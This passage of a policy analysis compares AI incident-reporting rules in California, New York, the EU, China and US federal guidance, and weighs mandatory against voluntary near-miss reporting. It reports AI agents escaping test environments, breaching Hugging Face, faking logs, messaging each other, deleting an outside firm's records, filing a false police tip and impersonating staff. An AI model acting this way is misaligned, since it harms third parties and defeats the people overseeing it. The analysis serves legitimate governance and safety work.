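SB 53 followed in 2025, and its early drafts covered more incidents than the final law. The 8 July draft, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 16 July hearing, would have required developers to report any unauthorised access to model weights. It also covered any deception of the developer, unless a test had been designed to elicit it. By the 11 September hearing, legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They limited certain categories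 to incidents that "actually result in harm", in the committee's words, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | If it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss or failure of control | If the failure is critical and demonstrably increases that risk | If it causes death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
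| Deception of the developer | No separate category | Always, except in tests designed to elicit it | With the same exception, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk to life or of serious injury |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |

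The July draft also defined catastrophic risk by harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which the enacted law shortened to "a single incident". The enacted law is stricter on casualties, since it lowered the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. But its shorter wording makes it harder to add up damage from a series of related events, such as losses that an agent causes at one company after another.

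State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The breach would probably have been easier to bring under SB 1047 than under SB 53, because a failure of controls would have qualified without any deception or injury. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or a comparable harm. SB 1047 and the deception clause in SB 53 both depend on a judgement about risk, but SB 1047 would have applied it to many more events.

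On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. If this was a critical failure of controls that increased the risk of critical harm, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A report might not have prevented the breach, but it would have warned the state while OpenAI was deciding how to continue its tests.

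SB 53's July draft would have covered more incidents without requiring this judgement. An agent's deletion of an outside company's records, in one of the Anthropic cases, could have qualified as a loss of control that damaged property. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case could have qualified as deception, with no need to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

### Crossed capability thresholds

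In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed amendments requiring developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when their models exceeded those thresholds, and document what they did in response.

The enacted law does not explicitly require developers to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and it sets no deadline for such a report. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The public may therefore learn that a model has crossed a threshold, but only when the developer releases the model. For models in internal use, large developers periodically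 send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments.

Control limits matter even less under SB 53. A developer has to report that a model crossed one only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law specifies or caused harm on the scale it specifies.

### California's plans for 2027

California does not appear to have amended the definition during its 2026 session. Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills sent to him by the 30 September deadline, and the National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* does not list incident reporting among their subjects. In November, an expert panel appointed by Newsom was still recommending that the state shorten the 15-day reporting deadline, which is good evidence that it had not changed.

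OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that he also told agencies to speed up two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a register of AI auditors.

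Newsom released the panel's recommendations on 18 November. They would widen the reporting of safety incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline alone would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. That would require a wider definition of a reportable incident, and whether that definition includes near-misses will depend on the bill legislators write.

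The recommendations would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would add to the office's duties under SB 53, which requires it to do little to learn from an event beyond reviewing developers' reports and publishing an annual summary.

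None of the recommendations are binding without legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In the same week as the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. CalMatters describes the suit as an effort to hold the company responsible for the attacks, which is a separate question from whether it should have reported them.

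### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It covered critical harm that had already occurred, as well as listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a critical failure of controls. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. The amended act is therefore unlikely to cover many near-misses that SB 53 leaves out.

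New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline, however. When Governor Hochul signed it, she announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. She also announced a new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's counterpart is SB 315.

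### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower bar for harm. Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it results, even indirectly, in one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
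- serious harm to property or the environment.

The harm must still have happened, but one seriously ill person or one badly damaged property could be enough. The definition sets no minimum amount of damage for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. This could matter when an agent steals personal data, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents. They must report relevant information about these incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines for providers of general-purpose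 models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. Under Commitment 9, a signatory must send its first report within:

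- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

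The category for cybersecurity breaches has no exact counterpart in the Act's list of harms, and it fits the Hugging Face case much better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but that does not prove that the Act required a report, since a cautious company might notify a regulator while disputing that it had to.

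Under the Code, near-misses are one of the grounds on which a company may have to reassess its safety framework, if they suggest that the risks from its models are no longer acceptable. Commitment 9 does not require the company to report the near-misses themselves. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near-miss indirectly, when the company explains why it reassessed its framework, but would not necessarily receive an account of the event. It would receive nothing if the company decided that the near-miss was unimportant.

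### China and the US federal government

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents have much shorter deadlines. Under measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure must report a "relatively major" or worse incident within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. The rules grade incidents largely by the damage done. They are written for whoever runs the affected network, so after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the duty to report would most naturally fall on the victim.

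The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local notes, although members of Congress have introduced bills that include incident reporting. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of California's reporting requirements if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover control incidents and near-misses that SB 53 omits, but they let companies set their own criteria, so it is doubtful that they would qualify.

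Also in October, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure from developers. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may feel pressure to comply, but the demand does not create a statutory duty to report. Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53's definition, its deadline or its penalty for failing to report.

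## The case for making near-miss reports mandatory

In GovAI's September 2026 brief on incident reporting, Zaheed Kara argues that the law should require developers to report near-misses as well as incidents. He values reports mainly because they can start investigations. He argues that thorough investigations are essential for understanding why an AI system misbehaved, and that current rules do not reliably lead to them. The investigations that followed the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but they were voluntary and limited in scope. EU rules require neither an independent outside investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons among developers.

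### What the brief would require of developers

Kara makes seven recommendations to policymakers, and most of them would create duties for developers:

1. Report near-misses. Anthropic would probably have had to report the false police tip, for example, although a spam filter caught it.
2. Report events caused by models during training, evaluation and internal use, when no customer is involved.
3. Undergo an independent investigation after a sufficiently serious incident or near-miss. To be independent, the investigators would need access to records and staff on terms that the developer did not set.
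4. Make it easier to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face could not do so when it disclosed the July intrusion.
5. Preserve the kinds of data that the law specifies. Anthropic could find its January breach months later because it still had the transcripts.
6. Take part in a trial of safe harbours, which would limit the use of an early and candid report against the company that made it. This is an incentive and adds no duty.
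7. Plan how to fix the failure. Somebody would then check that the developer had made the changes, and other developers would learn the lessons.

The fourth and fifth recommendations would apply before anything had gone wrong, so even a developer with no near-misses would have to do some work to comply. The third depends on what "sufficiently serious" means. To grade a near-miss, an authority must estimate the damage that nearly happened, rather than assess actual damage as it can for an incident.

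Kara uses "incident" broadly. His examples include the attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project, which did no known harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of "incident" that covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but did not. It calls the second kind near-misses, and the attempt would count as one. The article does not claim that this definition is ideal.

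If a law requires companies to report both incidents and near-misses, a company gains little by arguing that an incident was only a near-miss. The dispute is then over whether an event was a near-miss or was never dangerous. Legislators could start with a wide definition of a near-miss and narrow it later. GAO's *Biological Laboratories*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, found broad reporting thresholds useful in industries new to safety reporting.

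The second recommendation responds to the events of 2026, nearly all of which happened during training or testing. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also proposed a legal duty to report and classed frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation. But it covered only incidents after deployment. A law based on it would have missed most of the known cases from 2026, including the Hugging Face breach.

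### From rare disasters to a legal duty

The reasoning that supports a mandatory scheme has five steps:

1. The worst outcomes are too rare, or too costly, to learn from directly.
2. Near-misses share causes with those outcomes.
3. Usually only the developer sees the near-misses.
4. The developer gains by staying silent about them.
5. Therefore the law must compel disclosure.

The claim about rarity is empirical. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has not occurred in *n* independent runs of a model. If its true rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing no occurrences is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the rate.

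Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no catastrophe, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about one per 160 million runs. At that rate, a developer whose models complete a billion runs could still expect about six catastrophes. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the absence of catastrophes in this search cannot establish that. The calculation also assumes that all the runs carried the same risk and that the search missed nothing. Near-misses are more common, so they can provide evidence much sooner. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in ten of only 122 runs.

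Supporters of a reporting duty rely partly on a value judgement that nobody should have to suffer a catastrophe so that engineers can learn from it, even if they could learn a great deal. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, made a similar argument to Mission Local, saying "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do about it". Ziosi and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and acting late may leave society exposed. Near-miss reports would ease this dilemma if they supplied useful evidence before harm occurred.

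Whether they would depends on the second step, which is also empirical. In work for the US Department of Defense, CNA (2025), a research organisation, suggested that analysing near-misses "may help" identify precursors they share with actual mishaps. The Hugging Face case fits this pattern. In May the agents sent one another messages and gained unauthorised internet access, and both behaviours recurred in the July breach. An outside investigator who had heard about the messages in May would have had good reason to ask how well the test environment was isolated.

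But one case chosen with hindsight is weak evidence. We remember the warnings of May because a breach followed, and we do not know how many similar warnings led to nothing. Some near-misses may also have causes that would never produce a disaster. If a model fills in the wrong web form because a practice page failed to load, making the page more reliable may fix the problem, but it would do little to stop an agent that is deliberately evading its monitors. It is plausible that near-misses and disasters share causes when isolation or oversight fails, but supporters would need to show this separately for other kinds of event.

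### Who knows, and who gains from silence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, starts from the premise that managing the risks of frontier AI requires reliable, up-to-date information about the systems. During training and internal testing, most of that information is in the developer's own logs. If a model tries and fails to escape a sealed test network, there is no trace of the attempt anywhere else. Even agents that get out can go unnoticed, as Services Australia discovered. The Indian Express' *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* calls governments' failure to detect such intrusions a "terrifying asymmetry".

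The developer's advantage is smaller once other people are running the model. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told other leaders on 28 October that governments and businesses encounter their own serious failures and near-misses when they use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. When anyone can download a model, its developer may see nothing at all. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They want independent incident reporting for open models and agents too. The third step therefore supports a duty on developers most strongly for training, evaluation and internal use, the stages that Kara wants to add.

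It is hard to test whether developers gain by staying silent, because near-misses that they successfully conceal leave no public record, but their incentives are easier to describe. A company that discloses a near-miss may attract lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to competitors that learn to avoid the same mistake. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recognises that developers are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal exposure. Concealment is also risky, since a company may look much worse if a journalist or a victim discovers the event first. That risk is substantial when an agent has broken into somebody else's server, but slight when the whole event took place inside the company.

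The final step is a judgement about what the law should do. Someone could accept the other four steps and still think that the burden on developers, or the danger of leaking sensitive details, outweighs the benefit of mandatory reporting. The final step also rests on the empirical assumption that a legal duty would produce honest reports.

There are also alternatives to compulsion. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers joining a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes informal briefings of government "shaped by mutual agreement". Supporters of a duty would answer that a developer with something to hide can decline to join the scheme or leave the worst news out of the briefing. They think developers should not be free to choose whether to report when their silence endangers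 people who never agreed to the risk.

### Support for wider reporting

Many people who want governments to hear about near-misses do not ask for a legal duty to report them. Wong proposed a small international pilot, modelled partly on aviation, in which countries would agree on categories of incident and exchange information. He wanted to learn from near-misses that "may not trigger existing reporting requirements". But he said participation could remain voluntary, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

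ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from a US advocacy group, likewise proposed voluntary reporting with wide coverage. The database would have accepted reports of hazards as the OECD defines them, which include near-misses. The Indian Express calls for mandatory reporting, but of "serious misalignment incidents", which may not include near-misses.

*The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an October opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that near-miss records should state the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects, so that an evaluator in one country can compare its findings with a developer's in another.

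In September, Senator Scott Wiener said that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong. He has also claimed that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Together, these comments argue for a wider definition of a reportable incident and can be read as support for Kara's proposal, but Wiener did not ask for near-misses to be added to SB 53. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which leaves room for such an amendment without endorsing one.

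The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has gone further by making near-miss coverage a criterion for assessing countries. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge co-led the work. They assessed the readiness of 24 countries to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators that they divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. One indicator concerns incident reporting and the sharing of near-misses, and it has six questions:

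- Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents?
- Does the law oblige anyone to report them?
- Does the reporting explicitly cover near-misses?
- Do authorities pass the information on?
- Have authorities received and handled specific incidents?
- Have they responded to incidents listed in public databases?

Only six of the 24 countries reached the top two of five tiers on this indicator, which the assessment treats as "relatively stable arrangements". The tier reflects the whole indicator, so this figure doesn't show how many countries have laws that cover near-misses. The researchers also record a "no" whenever they find no public evidence, so they may have missed some arrangements. They recommend near-miss sharing, with a boundary between confidential and public information, but a country can share near-misses without forcing companies to report them.

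### The objection that developers already disclose

Developers disclosed many of the 2026 cases without a clear legal duty to do so. Anthropic, for example, told the Philadelphia police about the false tip. If companies will disclose such cases voluntarily, a legal duty may add little besides paperwork.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) gives an even better example for this objection. In October, Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice got back to the real one.

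The agents harmed nobody and no regulator required a report, but Trajectory and Epoch published accounts on the same day. Trajectory disclosed a gap in its own oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterwards. Neely concludes that voluntary reports like these can set standards before regulators do.

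Supporters of mandatory reporting can reply that much of the voluntary disclosure was partial. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine the Hugging Face case, but only events from the 18 days between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' messages in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records and got little. Under Kara's third recommendation, the company could not have chosen the dates or the questions.

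Disclosure also often followed an outsider's discovery, as in the Hugging Face case. Matias and Zhang note that other developers then quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. However, OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself and Anthropic found the police tip, though both companies were conducting reviews they had begun after the July breach.

Neely's explanation of the Trajectory case also supports a mandate. He thinks both organisations were candid because each was certain that the other would publish. A developer whose model nearly escapes from an internal test has no second organisation to publish an account. In those cases, the pressure to be candid would have to come from the law, which could compel reports only of near-misses that the developer had noticed. OpenAI itself has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation,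 according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

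## The case for keeping near-miss reports voluntary

Some opponents of a wider legal duty want the law to require reports only of serious incidents and to leave near-misses to voluntary channels, where they expect companies to speak more freely. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the largest developers, set out this view in an issue brief on 12 May 2026, two months before the breach of Hugging Face.

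### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum treats information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate activities, and believes that a scheme built for one will handle the others badly. The invoice agent's €40,000 payment against its instructions could lead to all three. The firm would first cut the agent off from the bank and try to recover the money, which is incident response. If the law covered a loss of that size, the firm would then have to notify the authority, which is incident reporting. Information sharing doesn't require a loss or a deadline. The firm could warn other businesses that the bank connection is easy to misconfigure, and they could pass on warnings of their own.

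The Forum treats near-misses mainly as a matter for information sharing. It accepts that they can matter for safety but considers voluntary channels "generally better suited" to revealing them. Sharing depends on trust, and companies "will rationally limit what they share" if doing so exposes them to reporting requirements. Broad mandatory triggers could therefore discourage companies from giving the early warnings that legislators want.

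In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving messages for one another. Under a law that covered only serious incidents, an OpenAI engineer could call someone at Anthropic that day and ask whether Claude models did the same. If the law also covered near-misses, the call would be evidence that OpenAI knew about a near-miss and thought it important. The company's lawyers might want to decide whether the messages were reportable before anyone called, so the warning could arrive late or not at all.

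This is plausible, but the Forum cites no case in which it happened. The effect depends on what triggers the duty to report. If the duty begins when a developer discovers a near-miss, it applies before the developer warns a competitor, so the warning adds little legal risk for a company that intends to report. Warning a competitor is riskier for a company that has decided to stay silent or is unsure whether the event qualifies. Doubtful cases could be common, so the Forum's concern has merit, though legislators could partly address it by preventing warnings from being used against the companies that give them.

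### What the Forum's members share

The Forum's brief names six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information of three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that somebody could exploit, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with models, including who is behind them and how they work;
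- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Companies that receive the information may use it only for nine listed purposes related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, monitoring and incident response plans. The Forum says it kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams able to act on it.

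The categories describe weaknesses, attackers and abilities, and many near-misses will fit one of them. For example, an agent that nearly escapes from a test network may reveal dangerous autonomy. The false tip to Philadelphia police is harder to classify, because nobody attacked the model and inventing a witness statement takes no dangerous skill. A member could probably withhold such an event without violating the agreement.

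So far only member companies have taken part. The Forum hopes to add other frontier developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. According to slides from NIST's workshop, held two days after the brief, the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no examples.

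Irregular's tests show how useful a warning between developers could be. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that a model had reached a real organisation's systems during one of these tests. In OpenAI's case, the target's invented name happened to match a real web domain, so the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario. The first company to spot it could have warned the others by phone, without involving a regulator.

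Yet Anthropic's breaches through Irregular took place after the Forum's agreement was signed, and Anthropic did not notice them until July; members can share only what they have found. A company can also free-ride by learning from the others' mistakes without sharing its own.

### The US agencies' voluntary channel

NIST, NSA and CISA offer a route to the government in the last three of their ten practices. The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe whom an operator should tell:

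1. Affected parties. The operator notifies anyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and shares timelines and transcripts with the people responding there.
2. Authorities to which it owes a legal duty. This includes any duty to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA.
3. Two specialist centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The operator may voluntarily tell them about control incidents and near-misses once it has made any mandatory reports.
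4. The public, where appropriate and as early as feasible.

If an operator chose to report a near-miss that compromised nobody and triggered no legal duty, the report would go straight to the two centres. The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on whether it compromised a system. The firm whose payment the bank blocked would explain that its agent had submitted the payment despite being told not to, and what led it to do so.

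That kind of explanation needs good records. The agencies ask operators to keep time-stamped logs that let investigators reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. They also want people to verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them.

Neither centre regulates AI developers, so a company can describe an embarrassing event to officials who have no power to fine it. NASA's voluntary aviation scheme likewise keeps reports from the regulator. But companies may still be cautious. The lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and suggests that companies have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege.

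Voluntary reports can also come from businesses that only use AI agents. The Mitiga executive who criticised the practices in TechRadar urges these businesses to publish their own near-misses, because a developer can see what its agent tried to do but only the business can see the effect on its systems. A duty on frontier developers alone would not capture that information.

### Support from outside the industry

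The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, has proposed a two-tier reporting scheme. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), the scheme would require reports of high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting of near-misses and operational failures could be voluntary. The article mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked only for prices, an incident that would presumably belong in the voluntary tier.

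The mandatory tier would be broader than California's SB 53 in some respects, because SB 53 covers a death only in particular circumstances, such as a loss of control, and has no separate category for disrupted infrastructure. The word "threats" could also cover some events before anyone is hurt. A two-tier law might therefore require developers to report the most alarming near-misses, depending on its wording.

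The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI have also supported a national incident database, though not necessarily the two tiers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a similar mixture. Organisations would have to report incidents covered by the rules, and voluntary reports and reports from citizens would supplement these. The paper also recommends a standard classification system and an investigative safety board.

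ARI's voluntary hub would accept reports from whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI as well as from developers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, collecting reports widely would also help NIST and others work out better categories. On this view, definitions precise enough for a law would come after several years of voluntary reports. But companies would choose which events went into the collection, so the categories might fit the events they were comfortable disclosing.

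Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. Voluntary near-miss reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they cannot be used to calculate a comparable rate for AI because nobody knows what share of near-misses companies report.

### Reasons to limit the duty to serious incidents

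Vague definitions do less damage in a voluntary scheme. If two companies read the agencies' definition of a control near-miss differently, they would only send different reports. If SB 53 used the same definition, a large developer that read it too narrowly could face a civil penalty. The Forum therefore wants precise definitions, written with input from the companies that must report. One objection is that companies would then help decide what they have to report, and that a voluntary scheme gives them even more discretion.

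A second concern is that companies would report almost everything to protect themselves. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements can lead to unnecessary data collection and information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. The Forum adds that an authority able to receive reports may not be able to act on them. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to see an email about a real breach.

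A simple model shows when defensive reporting is likely. Let *p* be the chance that the authority would judge an event reportable, *q* the chance that it would learn of the event if the company stayed silent, *F* the fine and *c* the full cost of filing. A company that thinks only about money will report when *p* × *q* × *F* is greater than *c*. Suppose the fine is $1 million and filing costs $5,000. If the authority is certain to find out, the company should report anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being reportable, and the authority will receive many trivial reports. If the authority has only a 1% chance of finding out, the company should report only events that are more likely than not to qualify.

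Over-reporting is therefore a greater danger for events that outsiders can see. Many near-misses leave traces only in the developer's own logs, and the fine may not be enough to make the developer report them. A voluntary scheme does not solve this problem either, because outsiders still cannot check what a developer has withheld.

Security is a better reason to give companies discretion. SC Media reported that the agents that reached Hugging Face got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in software that handled requests for code packages. A detailed report filed before a fix was available could have helped an attacker who obtained it. ARI's hub would address this by offering confidentiality and restricting sensitive system specifications to government agencies. Supporters of mandatory reporting can answer that it could include the same protections,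 and that a voluntary report with the same details would be just as dangerous if it leaked.

A legislature that fixed a list of near-misses now might also have to rewrite it soon, because the technology and the official guidance are changing quickly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to study what AI-specific reporting requires. Narrow laws can go out of date too, however. The Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53 in the law's first year. Legislators could instead let an agency revise the list.

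Conflicting state rules would make a wider duty more burdensome, though the Forum's brief does not mention them. From January, developers will already face different deadlines in California and New York. A US Senate bill would also require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. If every state wrote its own definition of a near-miss, a developer might have to assess the same blocked payment several times while repairing the agent.

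A single federal definition would remove much of that burden without making reports voluntary. SB 53 allows for an equivalent federal standard, but Congress has not enacted one.

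## The case for a mandatory list of precursor events and crossed thresholds

Legislators could require developers to report a list of events that tend to come before harm, such as an agent's attempt to leave its test network or a thief's attempt to copy a model's weights, even if no harm followed. The list could include capability thresholds, so that a developer also told the government when a model became able to do something dangerous. Reporting anything else would stay voluntary, which makes this a middle course between a general duty to report near-misses and a purely voluntary channel. British law already has a list of workplace "dangerous occurrences" that employers must report whether or not anyone is hurt.

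The main advantage of a list is that it makes clear which events must be reported. An engineer who finds that an agent tried to send its own weights to an outside server can check the list instead of estimating how close the company came to a disaster. It is also fairer to fine a company for failing to report a named event than for misjudging a vaguely defined one.

### Representative Moran's bill

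The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) takes this approach. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in June 2026 and described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to the news site PYMNTS. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that any of these had occurred:

- Evasion of control: a model behaves as if it is trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems.
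- Weight theft: somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, steals them or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to move weights out by itself.
- Cyber capability: a model could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure, on a scale or at a level of skill that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.
- AI research capability: a model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, and the developer has reason to think this could have serious implications.
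- Weapons capability: a model could materially help people to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them.
- Lucky escapes: one of the above was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it, such as a third party's actions or chance.
- Additions: the Secretary may add other capabilities and incidents by regulation.

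None of these entries requires harm. A failed attempt to steal model weights could be reportable, whereas California's SB 53 covers even a successful theft only if it leads to death or injury. The bill also covers a model that deceives an outside evaluator, which SB 53 does not.

The entry on lucky escapes requires developers to report only some near misses, depending on what prevented the harm. If an agent was about to break into a power company and failed only because the company's server happened to be offline, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own monitor had stopped the agent, this entry would not apply, although the attempt might still count as evasion of control.

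Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to set "capability or other thresholds" that determine which models and developers the law covers, after consulting developers and outside experts. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do the things on the list. This avoids a fixed test of computing power or revenue. But the duty applies only to models the Secretary has designated, and the Secretary may not know that an unreleased model exists. The regulations would therefore probably have to designate whole classes of models to cover the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face breach.

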